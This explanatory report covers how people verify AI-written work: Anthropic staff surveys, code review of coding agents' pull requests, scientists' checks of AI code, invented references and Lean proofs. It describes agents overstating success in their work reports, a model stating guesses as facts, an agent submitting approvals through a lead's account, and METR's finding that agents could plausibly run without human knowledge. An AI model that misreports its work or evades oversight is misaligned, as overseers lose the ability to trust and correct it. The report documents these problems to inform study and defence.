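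Others were unconcerned. One said they were learning faster because they could try out ideas more quickly. Another admitted to losing skills but no longer needed them and thought they would come back if necessary. A third said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Some compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, which freed most engineers from managing a computer's memory themselves. But programmers can ignore the machine code their compilers produce because it is almost never wrong, which isn't yet true of Claude's code.

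None of this measures skill, and people who had lost the ability to spot bugs would have trouble noticing the loss. Anthropic could test for it by giving the same engineers code with planted bugs every few months. Anthropic later analyzed customers' sessions and found that people who understood a task got better results from the agent, which supports half of the paradox. But that analysis didn't track anyone's skills over time, and subject knowledge seemed to matter more than a programming background, which fits the optimists' view.

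Some staff solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills. The worry about losing those skills has persisted since 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes an employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Fewer interventions

Anthropic's staff stepped in less often during 2025, according to the company's records. Between February and August, the average number of human turns per Claude Code transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December. The two analyses give different figures for August, 4.1 and 5.4, so they must count different things and don't form a single trend.

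Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help or because they were paying less attention. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months as the second fall, which favours the first explanation. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded. In 2026, Anthropic counted a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. If it used a similar rule in 2025, inattentive users would have raised the measured success rate. A session may count as a failure if an engineer catches a subtle bug and asks for a fix, but if she misses the bug, Claude may well miss it too and record a success.

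Both explanations are probably partly right. The tools clearly improved, and staff responded by supervising them less. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic writes that its staff often gave this model more access and interacted with it less than earlier models, because it was so reliable. Anthropic also warns that users have a natural incentive to watch more capable models less closely.

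### Who writes the code and who reads it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be an underestimate, because the attribution system has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. In August, Anthropic described Claude's share as "a large majority" in its risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

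People often leave out the conditions when they repeat these figures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a viral post that misreported a figure about 80% of the code as one about 80% of the engineers. It also recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic, then immediately narrowed the claim to some teams.

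A share of lines is a crude measure of reliance, because a thousand lines of routine tests count for a hundred times as much as a ten-line fix to a payment system. It also doesn't show how many of the lines anyone read.

Anthropic says less about reading the code than about writing it. It describes engineers as "directing and reviewing" Claude's work and says that human review has become a bottleneck. That is easy to believe, because the amount of code a typical engineer merged each day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If a colleague needed half an hour to read an engineer's daily output in 2024, they would now need four hours at the same pace. *When AI builds itself* doesn't say what share of changes people read before merging, or how closely they read them.

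Anthropic says that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the reviewer would have been a worthwhile addition. But the test can't show how many bugs human reviewers catch that Claude misses, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes monitoring of pull requests and of internal Claude Code use, so there are checks beyond the review.

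Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though Anthropic says there wasn't full consensus. If the staff are right, each line of Claude's code may need no more review than a colleague's, but there are far more lines to review.

### What later surveys and error reports add

Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's researchers also suspect staff overestimated the model's effect, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

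The poll was about output, so it doesn't update the 2025 answers on delegation. A survey of 18 staff in the April system card is more relevant to delegation. One of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Staff listed verification among its main weaknesses. The sample is too small to show how many staff think the model could already replace someone at that level. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nobody to about 27%.

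The April card also has examples of staff catching Claude's mistakes. One user found four factual errors in a tutorial Claude wrote, despite twice asking it to check its facts. In the same session, the user noticed that Claude had wrongly reported a training run as complete because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

Another user asked whether Anthropic's own interface for developers would reject two user messages in a row. Claude said no and gave an unconvincing reason for the padding in the code, then reversed its answer, citing an outdated rule from memory. The user asked it to run a test, which showed that the interface accepts them. The interviewees' rule worked well here, because one easy test settled a question that Claude had confidently answered both ways. But Anthropic drew the examples from internal reports of problems, so they can't show how many errors nobody noticed.

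Anthropic's staff know the technology about as well as anyone does, but they can also give Claude too much credit. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company looked into these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, Claude had carried out a plan that a person had specified. The problem continued with later models. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 often states easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is.

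### How far to believe the insiders

All participants in the 2025 study worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and had to give their names. About half of the responses came from staff who answered a post in internal chat channels, and the rest came from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions for or against it, may have been more likely to respond. Having to give their names may also have made staff less willing to criticize their employer's main product.

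This makes their caution more credible than their enthusiasm. Staff had little to gain by saying they could hand over only a small part of their work, although engineers may also like to be seen as careful. The productivity and code-share figures deserve more suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published the 80% figure while preparing to go public.

Anthropic can also benefit commercially when its staff say that Claude can't do their jobs, because its safety policy sets a threshold for models that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind. METR said the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the formal tests. It judged that the survey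 provided little evidence, given its size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic suspected that fewer staff in the April survey would have called Claude a replacement if the company had discussed the question with them, as had happened with the previous model. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also nudge people towards the answer their employer prefers.

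### Evidence from OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's snapshot of internal approval requests covers actions such as running commands, but doesn't measure how carefully its engineers read the resulting code.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how they use the models internally. METR used this access to study whether agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge, and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to do so on a small scale.

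## Code review in teams: who reads what the AI wrote

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of its code, and other companies report the same problem. When pull requests increase, a team can spend more time reviewing, read less carefully, or have AI do some of the reading.

### What review was for

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists purposes of review beyond finding bugs, drawn from earlier research, such as passing on knowledge, training newcomers and keeping a team aware of what is changing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes modern reviews as mostly brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. Still, projects in which more people took part in reviews had fewer bugs after release, though careful teams may just be better at both reviewing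 code and avoiding bugs.

This arrangement works only if people can read code about as fast as their colleagues produce it. If coding agents let everyone on a team open four times as many pull requests, each person's weekly reviewing goes from two hours to eight, a full working day.

When an engineer uses an agent, reviewers also can't assume that she understands the code as well as if she had written it by hand. She may not have read it, so her colleague may be the first person who does, and she may be unable to tell him why it works as it does. Agarwal and colleagues often found this complaint in the blog posts and Reddit threads they analysed, along with the complaint that AI-written code looks so polished that reviewers relax. These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools.

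### What reviewers say

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI, and 67% said pull requests had grown.

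In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% reported both AI and human review.

Manual review can be shallow. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. That figure excludes anyone who was fairly confident, so the answers about what reviewers do are more informative: 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Partial understanding matters more when reviewers don't know where to concentrate, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing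 AI-written code and applied them consistently.

CodeRabbit benefits if reviewers seem overwhelmed, and people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to answer the survey. But only 22% of respondents said their organisations count the bugs that reach users, so most of the others probably can't tell whether their reviews are getting worse.

Reviewers also say they are stricter with pull requests from AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% initially trusted those from AI less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. When some doubt remained, 44% would block a pull request from AI, compared with 19% for one from a person.

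An experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If agents make pull requests larger and more complicated, reviewers may miss more errors even if they intend to be stricter.

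### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects in 2025. The projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. Projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, typically deciding in under an hour, but only 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot, with a median decision time of 13 hours.

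A merge rate is a poor measure of code quality, because it depends partly on who can merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared five projects in which maintainers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Among pull requests that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. Agents got approval less often, but people also merged many of their own pull requests without any approval. Merge rates also depend on which projects are included. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from undisclosed agents and 78.9% of those from people, but within the same project, the agents' merge rate was four percentage points lower.

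Duma and colleagues found that 61% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no review, AI alone reviewed another 23%, and a person reviewed about 16%. But in projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, people reviewed the agents' pull requests about as often as the human ones (30% and 31%).

In those reviews, about a quarter of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding instructions to AI and other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per pull request from an agent and 0.74 per pull request from a person.

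Agarwal and colleagues tracked 2,860 projects until February 2026 and found that human review of AI agents' pull requests had become much more common. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% or so for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, compared with about eight hours for people's pull requests.

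However, many of these reviews came only from the person who ran the agent. The table averages over projects and the whole period since May 2025.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

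The share of agents' pull requests that had independent review depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as the author, she does, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for people's pull requests. If the agent is treated as a tool, she is reviewing her own work, and the share for agents drops to 25.4%. The lower figure seems more useful because, although she can catch the agent's bugs, if she misunderstood the problem when she described it, she will probably approve code with the same misunderstanding.

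Projects were most likely to skip human review when agents changed tests. Of those pull requests, 69% had no human reviewer, compared with 25% of bug fixes. Reviewers rely on passing tests when they judge other code, so a bad test that nobody read can let a real bug through, even though the test itself doesn't harm customers directly.

Studies have conflicting results on whether agents' pull requests get more discussion than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's. Comments from bots may explain some of the conflict. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within projects and found that agents' had more comments overall (about 2.4 each versus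 1.8) but fewer from people (0.66 versus 0.79).

Individual reviewers may also become less strict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approvals of human pull requests in those projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

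Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who trusted the code for good reasons would still inspect it just as closely. That argument is weak, since comments show what problems reviewers raise, not how closely they read. If agents improved during 2025, equally careful reviewers would have approved more and commented less. The study had no measure of code quality that could distinguish the two explanations. Its result is also compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, since projects could review more of the agents' pull requests while experienced reviewers spent less effort on each.

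### When the agent's summary is wrong

A reviewer who didn't watch the agent work often starts with a summary. Yang and colleagues found a false or overstated claim in 37% of the work reports they checked, which came from randomly chosen sessions in the SWE-chat logs. One researcher compared each report's claims with the agent's commands and their results up to that point, and another verified the labels. They left claims undecided when the evidence was missing, so the true share may be higher. Of the 162 reports with a problem, 57 had at least three.

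They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Agents had overstated their success in 69% of these claims, misreported what they had done or seen in 13%, given a wrong or unsupported technical explanation in 12%, and credited real work to the wrong place or version in 8%. Some claims had more than one fault. The sample probably underrepresents subtle errors, because a user had to notice each error first.

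Most of these agents had done real work, which makes their claims of success more convincing. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, and the pull request it was meant to repair still had conflicts. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the previous version.

Reviewers can check only some of an agent's claims by reading the diff. For example, an agent that has fixed an online shop's double-charging bug might say in its summary that it pressed the order button twice and saw one payment. The diff shows the fix, but not whether the agent pressed the button. The person who ran the agent can check the session's log, but a colleague reviewing the pull request may not have it. Tests that run automatically on each pull request help because their results don't come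 from the agent's summary, though they can confirm only what they cover.

The study looked at agents' reports to the people running them, and pull request descriptions may be more or less accurate than those reports. Reviewers do seem to notice some bad descriptions. Duma and colleagues cite research in which projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests if the description didn't match the code. But *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers respond faster to agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions. The code in those pull requests may have been simpler or better, but it would be worrying if tidy descriptions made reviewers less careful.

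Software can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or overstated claims, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find them.

### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request without tiring. The best measurements of how many bugs it finds come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang and He who studied work reports). The study used 1,000 past open-source code changes that had each introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before merging, and people found the other half later. The AI reviewers saw the code as it was at the time, weren't told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if they identified the bug in their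 five most serious comments.

The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. The newer model found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had caught only afterwards. The 64.2% is the best argument for adding an AI reviewer, because those bugs had got past whatever checks the projects used.

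The researchers put bugs that human reviewers had caught in the first group and bugs they had missed in the second, so the benchmark can't show that AI reviewers are better than people. It also counts only the bugs found, not the false alarms, and a team with hundreds of pull requests may soon ignore a reviewer that adds four useless comments to each. The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project.

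Giving a human reviewer an AI's comments doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both. In a controlled study that the benchmark's paper cites, expert developers who had an AI's review found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't save time. The comments drew their attention to the places the AI had flagged.

The main objection to having AI review AI-written code is that both may make the same mistakes. If an agent wrongly traces the double-charging bug to the order page, a reviewer built on the same model may accept that diagnosis. The AI reviewers in the benchmark sometimes relied on misleading descriptions and code comments, so an overstated summary can mislead them too. They also rarely ran the code, and even the best one did so in fewer than 10% of its steps. It remains unclear how much the errors of AI authors and AI reviewers overlap, because many of the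 benchmark's changes, which go back to 2015, predate coding agents. A different model would probably make a more independent reviewer than the one that wrote the code.

It can also be unclear who is responsible. LeadDev asked who is accountable if one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those who responded, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it, though in this scenario there may be no such person. Official records don't always make responsibility clear. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that for 71 of 263 merges at a start-up, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

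Most teams would therefore benefit from adding AI review, but using it to replace human review of important changes is risky. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for one cannot skip human review again until their record improves. Gill would have changes to payments, access rules or databases reviewed by an engineer who owns that area. CodeRabbit has an interest in making this look safe, but it makes more sense to sort changes by the harm they could do than by whether AI wrote them.

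### How Amazon changed its rules

Amazon tightened its review rules after failures in which the role of AI is disputed. The first, in December 2025, interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes (cited in Fortune, 2026). An employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", according to The Stack. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, but it still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

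Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026, including one that left customers unable to check out or see prices. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

An internal document for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to Fortune, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted this phrase before the meeting. An executive had also reportedly proposed that senior engineers sign off on some AI-assisted changes.

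Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it added no approval requirements for engineers who use AI. This doesn't contradict the reports of a reset, which describe extra reviews for changes to critical systems rather than for AI use.

Amazon says that in the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread too far. Although no AI wrote the code, this was still a failure to verify AI output. A rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied, but a second reviewer on every critical change might have known that the wiki was out of date.

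## Scientists: checking AI-written research code and references

Scientists often write code to find out something nobody knows yet, so they have no known answer to check its output against. An engineer fixing a double-charging bug, by contrast, knows that one order should produce one payment. Most scientists also work without regular code review.

### Why research code is hard to check

Suppose an ecologist asks an AI tool for code to measure how fast a bird population is shrinking, and the code drops some of the recent counts. It runs without errors and gives a decline of 3% a year when the true figure is 1%. She can't check the 3% against the true figure, because the project was meant to find it. A steeper decline may even look more interesting, so the mistake could be published as a finding. O'Brien and colleagues point out that coding errors were already causing retractions in healthcare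 and public policy before scientists had AI tools.

A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but no program can tell in general whether an analysis answers the scientific question. Tests also help less than in ordinary software, because writing a test requires knowing what the code should return, and researchers often don't. In O'Brien and colleagues' sample, only 29% of researchers regularly used unit tests and 34% regularly used code review. Skipping tests can be reasonable, since exploratory code that changes with every new idea may not be worth testing.

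### How researchers judged the AI's code

O'Brien and colleagues collected 527 written accounts of recent tasks in July and August 2025 and analysed 506 of them. Almost all the researchers worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 41% were student research assistants. The most common tasks were preparing data (24%), making charts (20%) and debugging (17%), followed by mathematical or scientific computing (12%) and statistical analysis (11%).

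| How the researcher judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the results | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the results with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a set of tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
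| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Did the maths by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that involve only the researcher and the tool, such as running the code, from checks that use outside evidence. Scientists mention references, known results, colleagues and hand calculation 99 times in total, so at most about a fifth of the accounts include any of these outside checks. The distinction may undervalue intuition a little, since an experienced scientist's sense of what a result should look like also comes from outside the AI.

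The figures probably understate how much people checked, because the researchers counted only what each account explicitly mentioned. They also treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of tests. Still, far more people said they regularly use unit tests than mentioned using any on the AI's code.

Whether running the code and looking at the output is enough depends on the task. Looking at a chart is enough to check that its bars are the right colour. Debugging is more worrying, because 31 of the 88 people who described it mentioned no check except running the code. An AI can make an error message disappear by deleting the rows of data that caused it, and the code will then run. People doing mathematical work were more careful, and only seven of 59 relied on running the code alone. One of the best checks came from someone preparing data, who made two small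 files with obvious right answers and ran the code on those first.

Experienced programmers didn't report more checks than beginners, or noticeably different ones. But people with less than about four years' experience tended to be more confident in the tool's ability to do the task than in their own, while people with more experience tended to be more confident in their own ability. Beginners may be using AI for work they couldn't do alone, which is also the work they are least able to check.

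Researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the output had no detectable link to which checks they reported or how many. It correlated more closely with their confidence in the tool (.33) and in their ability to do the task themselves (.30). Researchers may be relying on trust instead of verification, but short written answers measure checking only crudely, so the data could have missed a real link.

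These accounts mostly describe chatbots. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents, and only seven people named Claude Code. A scientist who uses a coding agent today may spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent ran the right ones.

### Reading the steps and looking at the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, instead of asking them how they check. Most of the analyses contained a mistake. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code and the data at each stage.

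In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. In 17 of the 31 times that someone noticed a possible problem but hadn't yet confirmed it, they then focused on the data.

Two of the tasks show why both kinds of check are useful. One asked for the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue, and the AI missed the products listed under "Nivea Men". Steps such as "keep the Nivea rows, sort by rating, take the first five" sound correct, and an analyst who only read them wouldn't learn that the catalogue had a second Nivea brand. One analyst found the second brand by looking through the data.

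The other task asked which city had the most incoming flights, and how many of that city's flights were a week away. The AI applied its filters in the wrong order. Suppose Delhi has 1,000 incoming flights, 40 of them a week away, and Mumbai has 900, with 60 a week away. The right answer is Delhi and 40. If the AI first keeps only the flights that are a week away and then picks the busiest city, it will answer Mumbai and 60. Mumbai does have 60 such flights, so the result table looks fine. The mistake is visible only in the order of the steps, and two analysts spotted it in the AI's explanation.

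Someone who redid the whole analysis independently would catch both errors, but would also lose most of the time that the AI had saved.

Analysts who check both the steps and the data can still miss an error. In the flight task, the AI had also counted bookings instead of flights. One analyst investigated because 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". Another was suspicious at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided the result looked more or less correct.

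Gu and colleagues had warned participants that the AI might be wrong and started them on an example with an error, so the participants were probably more alert than usual. But scientists generally know their own data better than these analysts knew theirs. Neither kind of check helps much when an analysis could reasonably go several ways. In the study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts mostly went along with whichever option the agent selected, and in research such choices can change the finding.

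### What publishers' surveys say about use and trust

Two academic publishers ran international surveys of researchers in 2025. Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers in 113 countries in August and September. According to a summary of its *Researcher of the Future*, 84% had used AI tools and 58% had used them for work, up from 37% in early 2024. Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August, and Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find* reports that 84% were using AI to help with their work, up from 57% in 2024.

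The two surveys therefore differ by 26 percentage points on use for work, though both have a headline figure of 84%. Both show a steep rise, but differences in wording or in who responded must account for much of the gap, so neither survey's level is very reliable.

Researchers use AI most for reading. In Elsevier's survey, 61% used it to find and summarise research and 51% for literature reviews, compared with 38% for analysing data. Using AI to write code may be more common in some places. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of over 6,000 researchers at two large German organisations, in which 43% did so.

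Wiley found that researchers' confidence in AI's ability to match human performance fell sharply as use rose, much as trust fell in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. But this confidence isn't quite the same as trust, because a researcher can think that AI summarises papers worse than a colleague would and still find its summaries good enough to use. Most respondents (85%) also told Wiley that AI had made them more efficient, according to Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment*.

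Wiley reports that 73% of researchers look to publishers for clear guidelines on AI, but as a publisher it has an interest in that finding. The headline results also include little about whether researchers check what the AI gives them.

### Counting invented references

Published papers offer more direct evidence. AI tools sometimes invent references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Looking up a title usually takes less than a minute, so an invented reference in a published paper means the authors, reviewers and editors either didn't check it or checked it badly.

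The largest count of invented references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large online collections. Such searches miss some real works because the title is garbled or the journal is obscure. The share of missing titles was fairly steady until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if 1.5% of titles were missing before chatbots and 1.9% afterwards, they would count 0.4% of references as invented.

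They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued. By August, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Subtracting the baseline removes ordinary false alarms on average, but it can't show which references are fake. It would also overcount them if researchers had started citing more real works that are hard to find.

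CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, that checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The team compared each reference with the record for its identification number, then searched for any title that didn't match. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

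About 91% of the references that the system labelled as invented really were, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The fakes it missed are a much bigger problem, so the audit's figure of one in 277 is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, the library that Topaz's team drew on, which is twice what the audit found in more than three years. The audit skipped references without an identification number, and a paper that doesn't exist is especially likely to lack one. Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't measure how many fakes it missed.

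Authors can miss invented references even when they check for them. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the project began when he used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked every reference, but an editor still found a fake one.

Inexperienced authors seem more likely to include invented references. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers. They may know the literature less well, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that newer programmers trust the tool more than themselves.

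### False alarms

Software that looks for invented references raises many false alarms. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from leading conferences on language technology. The software flagged 2,950 papers, but a manual check confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of them, or 10%. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference were confirmed, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The number of confirmed papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

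In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 71 real references and 33 that were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from three documents, so the exact numbers may not generalise. But if RefChecker did as badly on a paper with 40 references, one of them fake, it would flag about 20 real references along with the fake one. An editor would then have to look up about half the list by hand, which is still less work than looking up all of it.

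### What conferences and journals did

Preprint moderators and journals let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The team also traced preprints to their published journal versions and found 85% of the invented references still there.

The penalties have since become much harsher. The organisers of the ACL 2026 conference used software to search papers they had already accepted, and experts checked each reference it flagged. Over 100 papers cited non-existent work, and the organisers rejected them all. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv now suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output. According to 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, a Chinese engineering journal goes further and will retract the paper and bar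 all of its authors from the publishing society's journals for at least three to five years.

It is harder to say whether one invented reference should disqualify a paper. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors may have copied the entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. ACL's organisers reply, in effect, that authors must confirm every source themselves, wherever they found it. The organisers are right that authors must check, but a bad reference list doesn't prove that the research is bad.

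A fake reference can reveal very little about the rest of the work, as a July retraction by the American journal *PNAS* shows. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the researchers who wrote the retracted commentary had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of identification numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the references didn't exist. The researchers may well have read the real papers behind those numbers and gone wrong only at the last, most tedious step.

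Some evidence supports the stricter view. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, which suggests that papers with invented references often have other problems. That is a good reason to examine such a paper closely, but a weaker reason to reject it unread.

Better software could eventually catch most invented references, because it only has to check whether the work exists. Zhao and colleagues say that a more common error is citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Someone has to read the paper to catch that error.

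## Mathematicians: checking AI proofs by computer

Mathematicians can find out whether an AI's proof is right without trusting the AI, or even reading the proof, if it is written in a language that a computer can check. The language most popular among mathematicians for this is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. People still have to check that the theorem the computer confirmed is the one they meant, and they can end up with a correct proof that nobody understands.

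### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

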